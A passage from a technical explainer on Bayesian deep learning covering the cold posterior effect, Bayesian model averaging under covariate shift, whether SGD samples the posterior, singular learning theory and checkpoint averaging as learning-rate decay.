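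Even with repulsion between weights, two members can compute the same function, because the symmetries described earlier can place their weights too far apart to repel each other. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also apply the repulsion to the networks' outputs on a batch of training inputs. In their regression problem, this version came very close to the HMC predictions, while repulsion between weights, like the ordinary deep ensemble, missed the uncertainty between the clusters.

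On real images, the gains were small and uneven. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the NLL was 0.129 for an ordinary deep ensemble and between 0.124 and 0.125 for three versions with repulsion between outputs. On CIFAR-10, with a 32-layer residual network, the members of the repulsive ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar images, relative to familiar ones, than those of the ordinary ensemble did. But the repulsive ensembles had an accuracy of about 84.8 per cent, against 85.6 for the ordinary ensemble, and an NLL between 0.282 and 0.288, against 0.277. D'Angelo and Fortuin had no HMC reference for these networks, so the worse scores could mean either that the method approximates the posterior badly for networks of this size or that a closer approximation to the posterior predicts slightly worse.

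## When does the exact Bayesian average predict worse than ordinary training?

A checkpoint ensemble can predict better than Bayesian model averaging (BMA) because of how the two differ. BMA is guaranteed to predict best on average only if the prior and likelihood correctly describe how the data arose. When Wenzel and colleagues sampled data from the prior and likelihood of small networks, the ordinary posterior, at temperature T = 1, predicted best. Photographs and film reviews do not come from networks with random weights, so the guarantee does not cover them.

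### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues then sampled the posteriors of two networks, a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a text network on IMDB film reviews. They used Langevin dynamics with momentum, a preconditioner and a cyclical step size. For CIFAR-10, they ran the sampler for 1,500 epochs and averaged the predictions of 27 networks, each saved at the end of a 50-epoch cycle. They repeated the sampling at many temperatures.

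At temperature T = 1, the average predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD, which had an accuracy of 92.2 per cent. Below T = 0.1, accuracy and negative log likelihood (NLL) improved markedly, and even at T = 0.0001 the ensemble beat the single network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues call this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect.

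These temperatures are far from 1. At T = 0.0001, the sampler treats each of the 50,000 training images as if it occurred 10,000 times, and the prior's standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 100. Other researchers had already cooled their posteriors, in one case through a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning did well at T = 1.

They tested several explanations:

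| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sampler | Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on small synthetic problems | The two samplers agreed closely |
| Batch noise | Batch sizes from 32 to 256 on CIFAR-10 | T below 1 was best at every size |
| Too few samples | Extrapolation to an infinitely large ensemble | T = 1 was still worse |
| Sampling undoes SGD's good starting point | SGD, then 500 epochs of sampling, then SGD again | SGD regained its usual accuracy |
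| Augmentation and batch normalisation distort the likelihood | An image network without them | The effect remained, but the result was "slightly inconclusive" |
| Wrong prior variance | A range of variances | The best T was well below 1 for all of them |

The prior could still explain the effect, because changing its variance does not change its shape. When Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their prior, a typical one put most CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which a good classifier would not do. The effect was also stronger in deeper and wider networks.

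### Augmentation and curated labels

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attribute the effect largely to data augmentation. When they ran Wenzel's code without augmentation, the effect disappeared, and batch normalisation made little difference. They also interpret Wenzel's own experiment without augmentation differently, noting that T = 1 was close to the best temperature there.

Data augmentation gives some reason to cool the posterior. Wenzel's image sampler used randomly flipped and shifted copies of each photograph but counted them together as one observation. With shifts of up to four pixels in each direction, a photograph has at most 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions. If each version were as informative as a new photograph, the data should get 162 times the weight, which means T = 1/162, or about 0.006. The versions are nearly identical, so the justified temperature must be much closer to 1, and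 counting copies cannot justify T = 0.0001.

Augmentation cannot explain the result on film reviews either, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use it there. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC with the same text network at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and got the best accuracy and NLL at T = 1. The two studies used different samplers and different prior variances (1 against about 1/40). Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that predictions depended little on the prior variance over a wide range, so the sampler is a more likely reason for the disagreement.

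Without augmentation, the exact average beats ordinary training on CIFAR-10 in the HMC comparison, with 89.6 per cent accuracy against 83.4. But Wenzel's SGD network, trained with augmentation, reached 92.2 per cent. The comparison is rough because that network also had batch normalisation and about a fifth more training images, but it suggests that giving up augmentation to obtain a proper posterior can lower accuracy by more than Bayesian averaging raises it.

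Wilson and Izmailov defend tempering. They argue that if the model is misspecified, there is little reason to expect exactly T = 1 to predict best, so it is sensible to choose T to suit the data. They also claim that a cold posterior in one model is the ordinary posterior of another model with a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues say this argument is wrong.

The claim holds for regression with Gaussian noise. Raising a Gaussian likelihood with variance σ² to the power 1/T gives another Gaussian likelihood with variance Tσ², up to a constant, so cooling is equivalent to assuming less noise. The claim fails for classification. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 these become 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82 instead of 1. Dividing by 0.82 would restore a proper distribution, but the sum depends on the weights, so the division changes the posterior.

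The way people build datasets can explain the missing 0.18. Suppose two people label each image independently and the dataset keeps only images on which they agree. Both choose the first class with probability 0.9² = 0.81, both choose the second with probability 0.01, and they disagree with probability 0.18. Each published label then carries the evidence of two labels, so squaring the likelihood is correct. Laurence Aitchison's 2021 theory of cold posteriors uses this idea. It justifies T = 1/2 for two labellers and T = 1/10 for ten, so very low temperatures would need implausibly careful labelling.

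### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not agreed on a single cause of the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites work from 2022 in which the effect persisted even when the model handled data augmentation in a principled Bayesian way. It also cites experiments in which priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian weakened the effect.

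Their own experiments compare seven approximate methods, each with four priors, on three image datasets, without augmentation and with the temperature T varied from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The choice of method made a large difference and the choice of prior made little. Mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, benefited strongly from lowering the temperature. Temperature had almost no effect on ensembles whose members repel each other in weight space, and a slight effect on those with repulsion between outputs. The repulsive ensembles also predicted best overall.

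Cheng and colleagues cite another 2026 result, by Odgers and colleagues, that mean-field methods can underestimate the variance of the weights yet overestimate the variance of the predictions. Cooling partly corrects the predictions. The two-weight posterior from earlier, with variances of 0.0001 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one, shows how both errors can occur together. If these directions run diagonally to the weight axes, each weight has a variance of about 0.005. The independent Gaussian with the lowest KL(q‖p) gives each weight a variance of only 0.0002, which is 25 times too small. But its variance is the same in every direction, so it is twice too large in the steep direction, where small changes alter the fit to the training data most. Cooling to T = 0.5 corrects the variance in the steep direction but makes it even smaller in the flat one.

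SWAG also predicted best when its covariance was scaled down, which is equivalent to cooling a Gaussian. The reason may be similar, since half of SWAG's covariance matrix comes from a diagonal term that ignores correlations between weights.

Cold posteriors also help outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which an agent learns to estimate the future reward of each action. Lower temperatures were clearly associated with better play on a set of small video games. The paper also cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample. The proof does not apply to an agent that has just started to learn, because it has little data.

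Cheng and colleagues did not use HMC, so their experiments cannot show whether exact BMA needs cooling. Together with the HMC results, they suggest that approximate inference causes some of the benefit of cooling and augmentation causes some of the rest. An improvement from cooling is therefore weak evidence that the exact posterior predicts badly.

### Inputs that never varied in training

The evidence against exact BMA is stronger when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC averaged 70.9 per cent accuracy, about the same as a single SGD network (71.0) and well below a deep ensemble (77.0) or stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (78.8). On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC classified 44 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary training.

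*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces much of the exact average's poor performance under covariate shift to weights that the training data do not constrain. Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. In MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. A weight attached to such a pixel has no effect on any training prediction, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is identical to its prior.

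Take the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is zero in every training example and w₂ has a standard normal prior. Suppose the data fix w₁ at 1. Every posterior sample then contains a random w₂ with standard deviation 1. In SGD, the gradient of the fit with respect to w₂ is proportional to x₂, so it is zero for every example. Only weight decay acts on w₂, and it shrinks it towards zero. Now let a test input have x₁ = 1 and a non-zero x₂:

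| x₂ in the test input | Ordinary training | BMA, linear model (mean ± standard deviation) | BMA, with ReLU (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 ± 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 ± 3 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 ± 10 | 4.51 |

In the linear model, positive and negative values of w₂ cancel, so BMA predicts the same mean as ordinary training but with less certainty. In the last column, f passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Negative values then no longer cancel the large positive ones, so the mean rises with x₂. BMA therefore worsens the mean prediction only when the model is nonlinear, as all deep networks are.

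The same problem that affects pixels that are always zero arises when two neighbouring pixels always have equal values. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference keeps its prior spread. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any fixed linear relation among the inputs to a fully connected layer, and for such relations within the small image patches that a convolutional layer processes. Adding random noise to an image breaks these relations, while shifting the image mostly preserves them within patches.

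Their experiments largely fit this account. A fully connected network on MNIST had about 98 per cent accuracy on clean digits with either HMC or ordinary training. With added Gaussian noise, accuracy fell to 43 per cent with HMC and 71 per cent with ordinary training. HMC also did worse when the noise was confined to directions in which the training images hardly varied, but ordinary training did not. Very small training sets cause the same problem, because many relations then hold by chance. With 50 training digits, accuracy was 53 per cent with HMC and 66 per cent with ordinary training, but with 1,000 digits the two were level.

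Checkpoint ensembles avoid the problem because they lack the exact posterior's spread in the flattest directions. This makes them a worse approximation to the posterior, but their predictions are more robust. SGD has no gradient noise in these directions, so all the late checkpoints have weights near zero there. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues give this as the reason SWAG performs well on changed inputs. The members of a deep ensemble also have small weights in these directions.

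The exact average has some advantages on unfamiliar data. HMC's confidence distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other kinds of images slightly better than a deep ensemble's did, so its extra uncertainty can be useful. In another test, ten pixels revealed the correct digit during training but not at test time. With a convolutional network, HMC was 64 per cent accurate, compared with 49 per cent for ordinary training and 73 per cent for a deep ensemble.

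A better prior removes part of the weakness. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a corner pixel is as likely to matter as a central one. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues instead gave the first-layer weights a small prior variance in directions where the training inputs vary little. This raised HMC's accuracy from 33 to 58 per cent for a convolutional network on noisy MNIST digits, but helped little when the digits were made brighter or foggy.

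Cooling is a less reliable remedy. At T = 0.01, HMC did better on some kinds of noise but worse on brighter images, with no significant improvement on average. Cooling probably helps with noise because it tempers the prior, which makes the standard deviation of a weight that the data don't constrain ten times smaller. Tempering only the likelihood would leave that standard deviation unchanged.

### Did HMC miss part of the posterior?

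One objection to the HMC results is that the chains may not have covered the posterior properly. Most of their predictions matched but some of their weights did not, and the posterior is a distribution over weights. The chains could have moved quickly among many narrow basins and spent too little time in the wide ones. If wide basins contain simpler functions that generalise better, the true Bayesian average would predict better than the HMC average did.

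The convergence checks don't rule this out. A long enough HMC run spends the right share of its time in each basin, even if it moves between them quickly. But several chains of limited length can all be biased towards basins that are easy to reach, and comparing the chains would not reveal the bias.

The objection also assumes that exact BMA cannot predict worse than SGD, which is guaranteed only if the prior and likelihood are right. HMC beat the SGD network on clean CIFAR-10 images, so there is no poor result to explain there. For corrupted images, the argument about unconstrained weights applies to the exact posterior, so even a perfect sampler would draw those weights at random. Incomplete coverage of the posterior may have affected how poorly HMC did on these images, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause. It is a more serious concern for comparisons that use HMC as the reference for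 how Bayesian a method that uses less compute is.

### When no single hypothesis is right

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) can fail when the posterior becomes too narrow, as well as when it stays too wide, as it does with unconstrained weights. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) describes BMA as "soft model selection". As data accumulate, BMA collapses onto one hypothesis, even when no hypothesis is right and a combination would predict better.

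In Minka's example, a point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and each hypothesis is one of those circles. A majority vote of the three hypotheses is always right, but BMA concentrates its weight on whichever circle fits slightly better than the others, so its accuracy falls as the training set grows.

The exact Bayesian average can quickly put nearly all its weight on one hypothesis. Suppose each hypothesis gives probability 0.8 to the label it predicts and 0.2 to the other. Each extra error then divides a hypothesis's posterior probability by four relative to its rivals. A hypothesis with five fewer errors than another is favoured by 1,024 to 1, even if both have made thousands. Minka notes that BMA eventually chooses a hypothesis with an error rate of 19.99 per cent over one with 20 per cent. By comparison, a majority vote of three hypotheses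 that each err independently 20 per cent of the time is wrong in only 10.4 per cent of cases.

His remedy is to treat each combination as a hypothesis and apply BMA to the combinations, so that BMA can settle on an equal vote if that fits the data best. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues call this approach Bayesian model combination in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*.

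How far this applies to neural networks depends on what a single network can represent. A large network can often compute nearly the same function as an average of several smaller ones, so BMA over its weights already includes the combination. If no setting of the weights gives the right probabilities, averaging separately trained networks can still help after the posterior has narrowed. For this reason, Wenzel and colleagues mention alternative posteriors, derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, that reward disagreement among ensemble members.

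Misspecification of this kind is a poor explanation for the cold posterior effect, because cooling makes the collapse faster. Statisticians who work on misspecified models have mostly proposed temperatures above 1, which slow the collapse.

Checkpoint and deep ensembles usually weight every member equally, regardless of the number of training examples. Equal weighting differs from BMA when one member has a much higher posterior probability than the others, but it keeps the benefit of combining their predictions. That benefit depends on members making different errors, so it is smaller for checkpoints from one run than for independently trained networks.

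## Does training choose functions in proportion to their posterior probability?

A single SGD run samples the posterior badly, because its weights hardly move in directions that the data don't constrain. But Bayesian model averaging only needs functions in the right proportions, which many separate runs could provide. If runs arrive at each function with a frequency proportional to its posterior probability, each trained network is a sample from the posterior over functions.

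In linear regression, training can choose functions exactly in proportion to their posterior probability. In the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from the previous section, x₂ was zero in every training example, so the posterior for w₂ is the same as its prior. Suppose we draw the starting weights from the prior and run gradient descent without weight decay. The gradient for w₂ is always zero, so w₂ keeps its starting value while w₁ moves to 1. Across many runs, w₂ therefore has exactly the posterior distribution. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 proof of this result for linear regression in general, and tests how closely it holds for neural networks.

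### Counting the functions that training finds

In their main experiment, the task was to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, with 10,000 training images. They defined a function as the list of labels that a network gives to 100 fixed test images, so there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. They gave a function likelihood 1 if it labels every training image correctly and 0 otherwise. For a function that fits, the posterior probability is then

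P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S)

where P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, and P(S) is the evidence, the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set S.

To estimate how often SGD finds each function, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times. Each run started from new random weights and stopped after the first epoch with perfect training accuracy. To estimate each function's posterior probability, they drew a million functions from the posterior of a Gaussian process. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs for any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and in the infinite-width limit the posterior under squared-error loss has an exact formula.

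The two samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Gaussian-process draws. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of both. The two estimates of these functions' probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten, even though the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10^−30. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process.

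The 913 functions provide fewer than 913 independent pieces of evidence. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole list of 100 labels is close to the product of the labels' individual probabilities. Only a few images were difficult, so two methods that agree on how often each of these gets the wrong label will agree on nearly all the lists. The agreement is still useful because Bayesian model averaging also predicts one image at a time.

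The runs stopped too early for a stationary distribution to explain the result. Mingard and colleagues instead compare the volume of weight space that computes a function with the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, training could favour the one with less volume by a factor of 100 and still almost never find it. They note a similar pattern in evolution, where the RNA structures produced by the most gene sequences tend to appear first.

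On this account, agreement should weaken when the volumes differ less. They tested this by randomising 20 per cent of the training labels. Functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs. Test error was 13.4 per cent for the trained networks and 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process.

### How far the agreement goes

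The optimiser and its settings changed the results noticeably. The table shows average test errors on the even-odd task with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, like Adam, scale the step separately for each weight.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13 |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20 |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67 |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14 |
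| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63 |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23 |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02 |

The Bayesian posterior is the same in every row, so it cannot explain why the error varies by a factor of 2.6. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, which is fair on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude. But in relative terms they are larger than most gains from checkpoint averaging. Training with Adam for another 64 epochs after the first perfect fit lowered the error from 2.20 to 1.73 per cent and brought the function probabilities closer to the Bayesian ones.

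The agreement also depends on the amount of data. With Adagrad and squared-error loss, the results were:

| Training images | Error after training (%) | Error of the Gaussian process (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.68 | 5.29 |
| 5,000 | 1.24 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 1.14 | 1.61 |

With 1,000 images, only about 40 per cent of the training outcomes were functions that the Gaussian process also found. The optimiser apparently adds a useful bias, which matters less with more data.

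Agreement was weaker for a recurrent network trained on film reviews. Functions that appeared in both the training runs and the Bayesian draws made up 77 per cent of the runs and 54 per cent of the draws, though some of the mismatch is probably sampling error because there were only 2,200 runs.

The Gaussian process is a weak point of the method. With cross-entropy loss it has no exact formula, and the approximation that Mingard and colleagues used tends to give probabilities that are too low. They multiplied these probabilities by a constant to make them add up to 1. The constant was 3.59 for the even-odd task, 97 for a small set of radar measurements and 115,000 for the film reviews. This preserves the ranking of the functions, but some of the agreement in absolute size comes from the rescaling itself. The infinite-width limit also leaves out feature learning, in which the hidden layers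 adapt to the data.

The HMC results on CIFAR-10 allow a check that doesn't rely on Gaussian processes, because a deep ensemble averages the outcomes of separate training runs. On this harder task, the ensemble's predictions were close to HMC's but measurably different.

### Guessing the weights

Another way to avoid Gaussian processes is to draw random weights until a network fits the training data. Every network that fits is an exact posterior sample under the 0-or-1 likelihood. As *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) points out, the share of networks that fit also estimates the evidence, which is the probability of fitting the data. The method only works for small training sets. A random function fits 20 binary labels about once in a million tries, and although networks can do better, their odds still fall quickly as the training set grows.

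Such experiments test the volume hypothesis, which *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes as the idea that good solutions fill more of weight space than bad ones. If so, SGD would find good solutions mainly because there are more of them. The results conflict. Networks with guessed weights generalised poorly in one set of experiments, but experiments using another method, borrowed from molecular simulation, supported the hypothesis.

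Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*) noticed that the two sets of experiments used different amounts of data. Using dataset sizes in between, they estimated how much of a binary network's weight space gives each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, as it did in the Adagrad results.

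Whether the posterior alone explains good generalisation also depends on the architecture, even in matrix factorisation, a simple model of a network. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that guessing in this model generalises better as depth increases and worse as width increases.

### Why degenerate solutions have more posterior probability

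Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains why some solutions fill more volume than others. It covers models in which many settings of the weights can give the same function. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. For small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor that appears where flat valleys cross,

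V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. With one weight and loss w², the loss is below ε when w is within √ε of zero, so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, w can be up to ε^(1/4) from zero, so λ = 1/4. If we make ε 10,000 times smaller, the first region shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second only by a factor of 10. If the loss is quadratic in all d weights, λ = d/2. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. Neural networks usually have degenerate solutions, where the loss is flatter than quadratic in many directions, so λ is smaller than d/2.

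The posterior probability of a region is proportional to the integral of exp(−nL(w)) over its prior, where n is the number of training examples and L here is the loss without the prior term. Weights with a loss much more than 1/n above the minimum contribute little. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL)·V(1/n), which is proportional to exp(−nL)·n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

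F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 20.

| n | F, simple solution | F, complex solution | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179.1 | 238.2 | about 10^26 to 1 for the simple one |
| 10,000 | 1,192.1 | 1,184.2 | 2,700 to 1 for the complex one |
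| 100,000 | 11,115.1 | 10,230.3 | about 10^384 to 1 for the complex one |

The preference changes abruptly at about 9,100 examples. The odds are 100 to 1 for the simple solution at 8,600 examples and almost 100 to 1 against it at 9,630. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes such jumps in the posterior at critical sample sizes. If both solutions had the same loss, the odds for the simple one would keep growing as n^10.

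Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, found such a jump in a small attention network that learns to copy the previous token. Their Bayesian theory predicts that the copying pattern appears abruptly at about 300 training sequences. They observed the transition both when they sampled the posterior and when they trained the network with Adam, so in this case ordinary training followed the posterior closely enough to change solutions at a similar amount of data. In a version with linear attention, the pattern emerged gradually.

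### Late training as diffusion through a porous medium

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to SGD. In *Almost Bayesian*, Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker try to connect the two. They treat the weights late in training as a particle diffusing through a porous medium such as soil, whose pores correspond to regions of low loss. Dead ends and narrow channels slow the particle down.

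In ordinary diffusion, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of time. In their model it grows as

R(t) ∼ t^(d_s/2λ)

The spectral dimension d_s measures how quickly the run reaches new low-loss settings. When d_s = λ, diffusion is ordinary, and a lower d_s means slower movement. If the run settles into a steady state in a region where λ is constant, its distribution there is

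p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D)

where the diffusion coefficient D depends on λ, on d_s and on a length scale ξ. (The formula leaves out a constant that contains the learning rate.) Since the likelihood is exp(−nL(w)), this is a tempered likelihood with T = nD. But D differs between regions, so SGD has no single temperature. It gives extra weight to some regions because others are hard to reach.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured how far the weights moved in small language models and in image networks. A power law fitted the distances well, with an r² of 0.98 or higher. In the smallest language model the exponent was 0.33, so ten times as many steps took the weights about twice as far. In ResNet18, an image network, it was 0.004, so ten times as many steps took them less than 1 per cent further. However, the researchers calculated d_s from the same fitted curves. The good fit therefore supports slow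 diffusion, but doesn't independently show that λ controls its speed.

They tested the link with the posterior on a toy problem, separating two interlocking crescents of points. They trained a small network from 500 random starts, clustered the solutions, and compared the share of SGD solutions in each cluster with the share of samples from Langevin dynamics. SGD favoured one cluster too strongly. After they corrected for the predicted temperature, the KL divergence between the two sets of shares was only 0.009.

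This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number, because they chose ξ by how well the theory fitted the SGD results and started the Langevin chains from SGD solutions with low loss and low λ. The comparison could not reveal regions that neither method visited. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also say that their theory explains the results of Mingard and colleagues, but the theory describes a steady state after long training, whereas Mingard and colleagues stopped their runs at the first perfect fit. The argument about basins of attraction suits those runs better.

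### Drift towards degenerate solutions

Noise can also move a run towards solutions with a lower λ after the loss has reached zero. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies Langevin dynamics that starts at zero loss, in the limit where the noise is too weak to raise the loss, so the weights can only move along the set of perfect solutions.

One of his examples, with the exponents filled in, has two weights, x and y, and loss x⁴y². The loss is zero on both axes. It rises as y² away from the x-axis, so λ = 1/2 there, and as x⁴ away from the y-axis, so λ = 1/4 there. A run that starts on the x-axis is in a valley that widens towards the origin, with width proportional to 1/x². Random movement therefore produces a net pull towards the origin, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Once the run reaches the origin, it switches to the y-axis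 and never returns.

Larsson's analysis suggests that training runs generally pass through more and more degenerate solutions and end at the most degenerate ones they can reach without leaving zero loss. He identifies the likely limiting process but doesn't prove that the dynamics converge to it. His results assume equally strong noise in all directions and a smooth loss, assumptions that exclude ordinary SGD and ReLU networks.

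A similar drift may explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Ben Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo a prime p. They estimated λ during training by sampling weights around the current ones and measuring how much the loss rose. Averaged over 100 runs with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, λ rose to a peak, then fell while test accuracy climbed sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. This fits a move from a complex, memorising solution to a simpler one that generalises.

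Their formulas for λ are weaker evidence for this than the measured fall in λ. For these settings, the memorising formula gives at most ½ × 53 × 1,024, or about 27,000, while the generalising formula gives ½ × 1,024 × 158, or about 81,000. The generalising value should be lower, but it is higher unless the final network effectively uses fewer than about a third of its hidden units. The two values are also not fully comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as fixed.

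Cullen and colleagues distinguish which solution has the most posterior probability from when SGD reaches it. The free energy changes with the number of training examples, which stays fixed during grokking. A run can therefore spend a long time at a memorising solution even if nearly all the posterior probability lies elsewhere.

### Long time and no noise

These theories take two limits, long training time and weak noise, and the result depends on which is taken first. At a fixed noise level, Langevin dynamics eventually samples the whole posterior, regardless of where it started. Weakening the noise afterwards concentrates this distribution on the solutions with the lowest loss, wherever they are. But if the noise vanishes first, the run can't cross any barrier, so however long it continues, it only reaches solutions connected to its starting point, as in Larsson's analysis.

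If a barrier raises the loss by 0.001 per example, and there are 50,000 training examples, the time to cross it grows roughly as e^(50/T). This factor is about 150 at T = 10 and about 5 × 10^21 at T = 1. Real training falls between these limits, with some noise and limited time.

Lowering the training noise can also change the posterior itself. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Langevin training with noise temperature T and weight decay γ samples a posterior with noise variance T/2 and prior variance T/γ. The prior therefore stays fixed as T approaches zero only if γ falls in proportion to T.

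The earlier two-basin example shows how the order affects an ensemble. One basin holds 90 per cent of the posterior and predicts a class with probability 0.9. The other holds 10 per cent and predicts the same class with probability 0.3, so exact Bayesian model averaging gives 0.84.

| Training | Average within one run | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Long enough to cross the barrier many times | 0.84 | 0.84 |
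| No crossing, 90 per cent of starts lead to the first basin | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.84 |
| No crossing, half the starts lead to each basin | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.60 |

Mingard and colleagues' results support something like the middle row. They recorded one function per run, so their experiments don't show how the function changes during a run. They see their findings as supporting deep ensembles, which also take one network from each run. If the middle row's conditions hold, ten independent runs give ten draws from the posterior over basins, while ten late checkpoints from one run give only one.

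Real basins may be less isolated than in this example, since the HMC chains moved between regions with very different predictions. But a path of low loss only helps if SGD follows it during training and spends the right share of time in each part, which a run still drifting towards more degenerate solutions does not do. In grokking, checkpoints saved before the transition all memorise the training data, so averaging more of them would not add the solution that generalises.

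## Does checkpoint averaging help for Bayesian reasons or because it cancels noise?

A late checkpoint reflects both the progress of training so far and random errors from the most recent batches. Averaging several checkpoints cancels some of these errors, which would improve predictions even if the checkpoints did not approximate samples from a posterior. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training also reduces these errors. If noise cancellation explains the benefit, averaging is a low-compute substitute for lowering the learning rate.

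Pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, is a good place to compare the two explanations. Developers average checkpoints at large scale in this phase, and several groups have also trained the same model with a decaying learning rate. Their comparisons show how much of the benefit noise cancellation can account for.

### Averaging as learning-rate decay

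Suppose a run starts at weights w_0 and makes four updates, u_1 to u_4, each of which already includes the learning rate. The first checkpoint is w_1 = w_0 + u_1, the second is w_2 = w_0 + u_1 + u_2, and so on. All four checkpoints contain u_1, three contain u_2, two contain u_3 and only the last contains u_4. Their mean is therefore

(w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4)/4 = w_0 + u_1 + ¾u_2 + ½u_3 + ¼u_4

This looks like the end point of a run whose learning rate fell in a straight line. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, give the general rule. If checkpoint j has weight c_j in the average, then update i has weight

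W_i = c_i + c_(i+1) + … + c_k

which is the total weight of the checkpoints that contain it. The rule also works backwards, since c_j = W_j − W_(j+1). Any schedule that never rises and stays between 1 and 0 therefore corresponds to one set of checkpoint weights.

A plain mean of checkpoints imitates a linear learning-rate decay. An exponential moving average, which favours recent checkpoints, imitates a rate that stays high and then drops sharply. Another popular decay curve is 1 − √s, where s is the fraction of the decay completed. It drops fastest at the beginning, so imitating it gives the oldest checkpoint the most weight, about 41 per cent when there are six. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* names this curve for its merge of six checkpoints but says that recent ones get more weight, which by Tian's rule would imitate a different decay.

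The identity is exact for the updates a run actually made, whatever the optimiser. The checkpoint average only approximates the final weights of a run with a decaying learning rate, because each gradient depends on the current weights. With a smaller second step, the run would have computed its third gradient at different weights. For example, in noiseless gradient descent on a single weight, with loss ½aw², a starting point of 1 and εa = 0.1, the mean of the four checkpoints is 0.774. A run whose learning rate falls to ¾, ½ and ¼ of its initial value after the first step ends at 0.771.

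In *QAM*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) show that this gap shrinks with the square of the step size and derive checkpoint weights that remove it for any quadratic loss. In the example, these weights are about 0.09, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.09, compared with 0.25 each in the plain mean. For other losses, some error is unavoidable because two losses can produce identical checkpoints at a constant learning rate but different end points under decay.

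Wang and colleagues also tested whether imitating decay more closely gives a better language model. They averaged public checkpoints of two models, with three and nine billion weights, over shorter and longer stretches of training. Over the shortest stretches, about 0.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), their averaging weights did worse than Tian's in 21 of 36 comparisons. Over the longest, about 1.5 trillion tokens, they did better in 29 of 36. This fits the rival explanation, since Tian's approximation should be worst over long stretches. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiments did not include decayed runs. Part of the largest difference also came from a merged model that failed to generate usable answers.

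### Noise and lag

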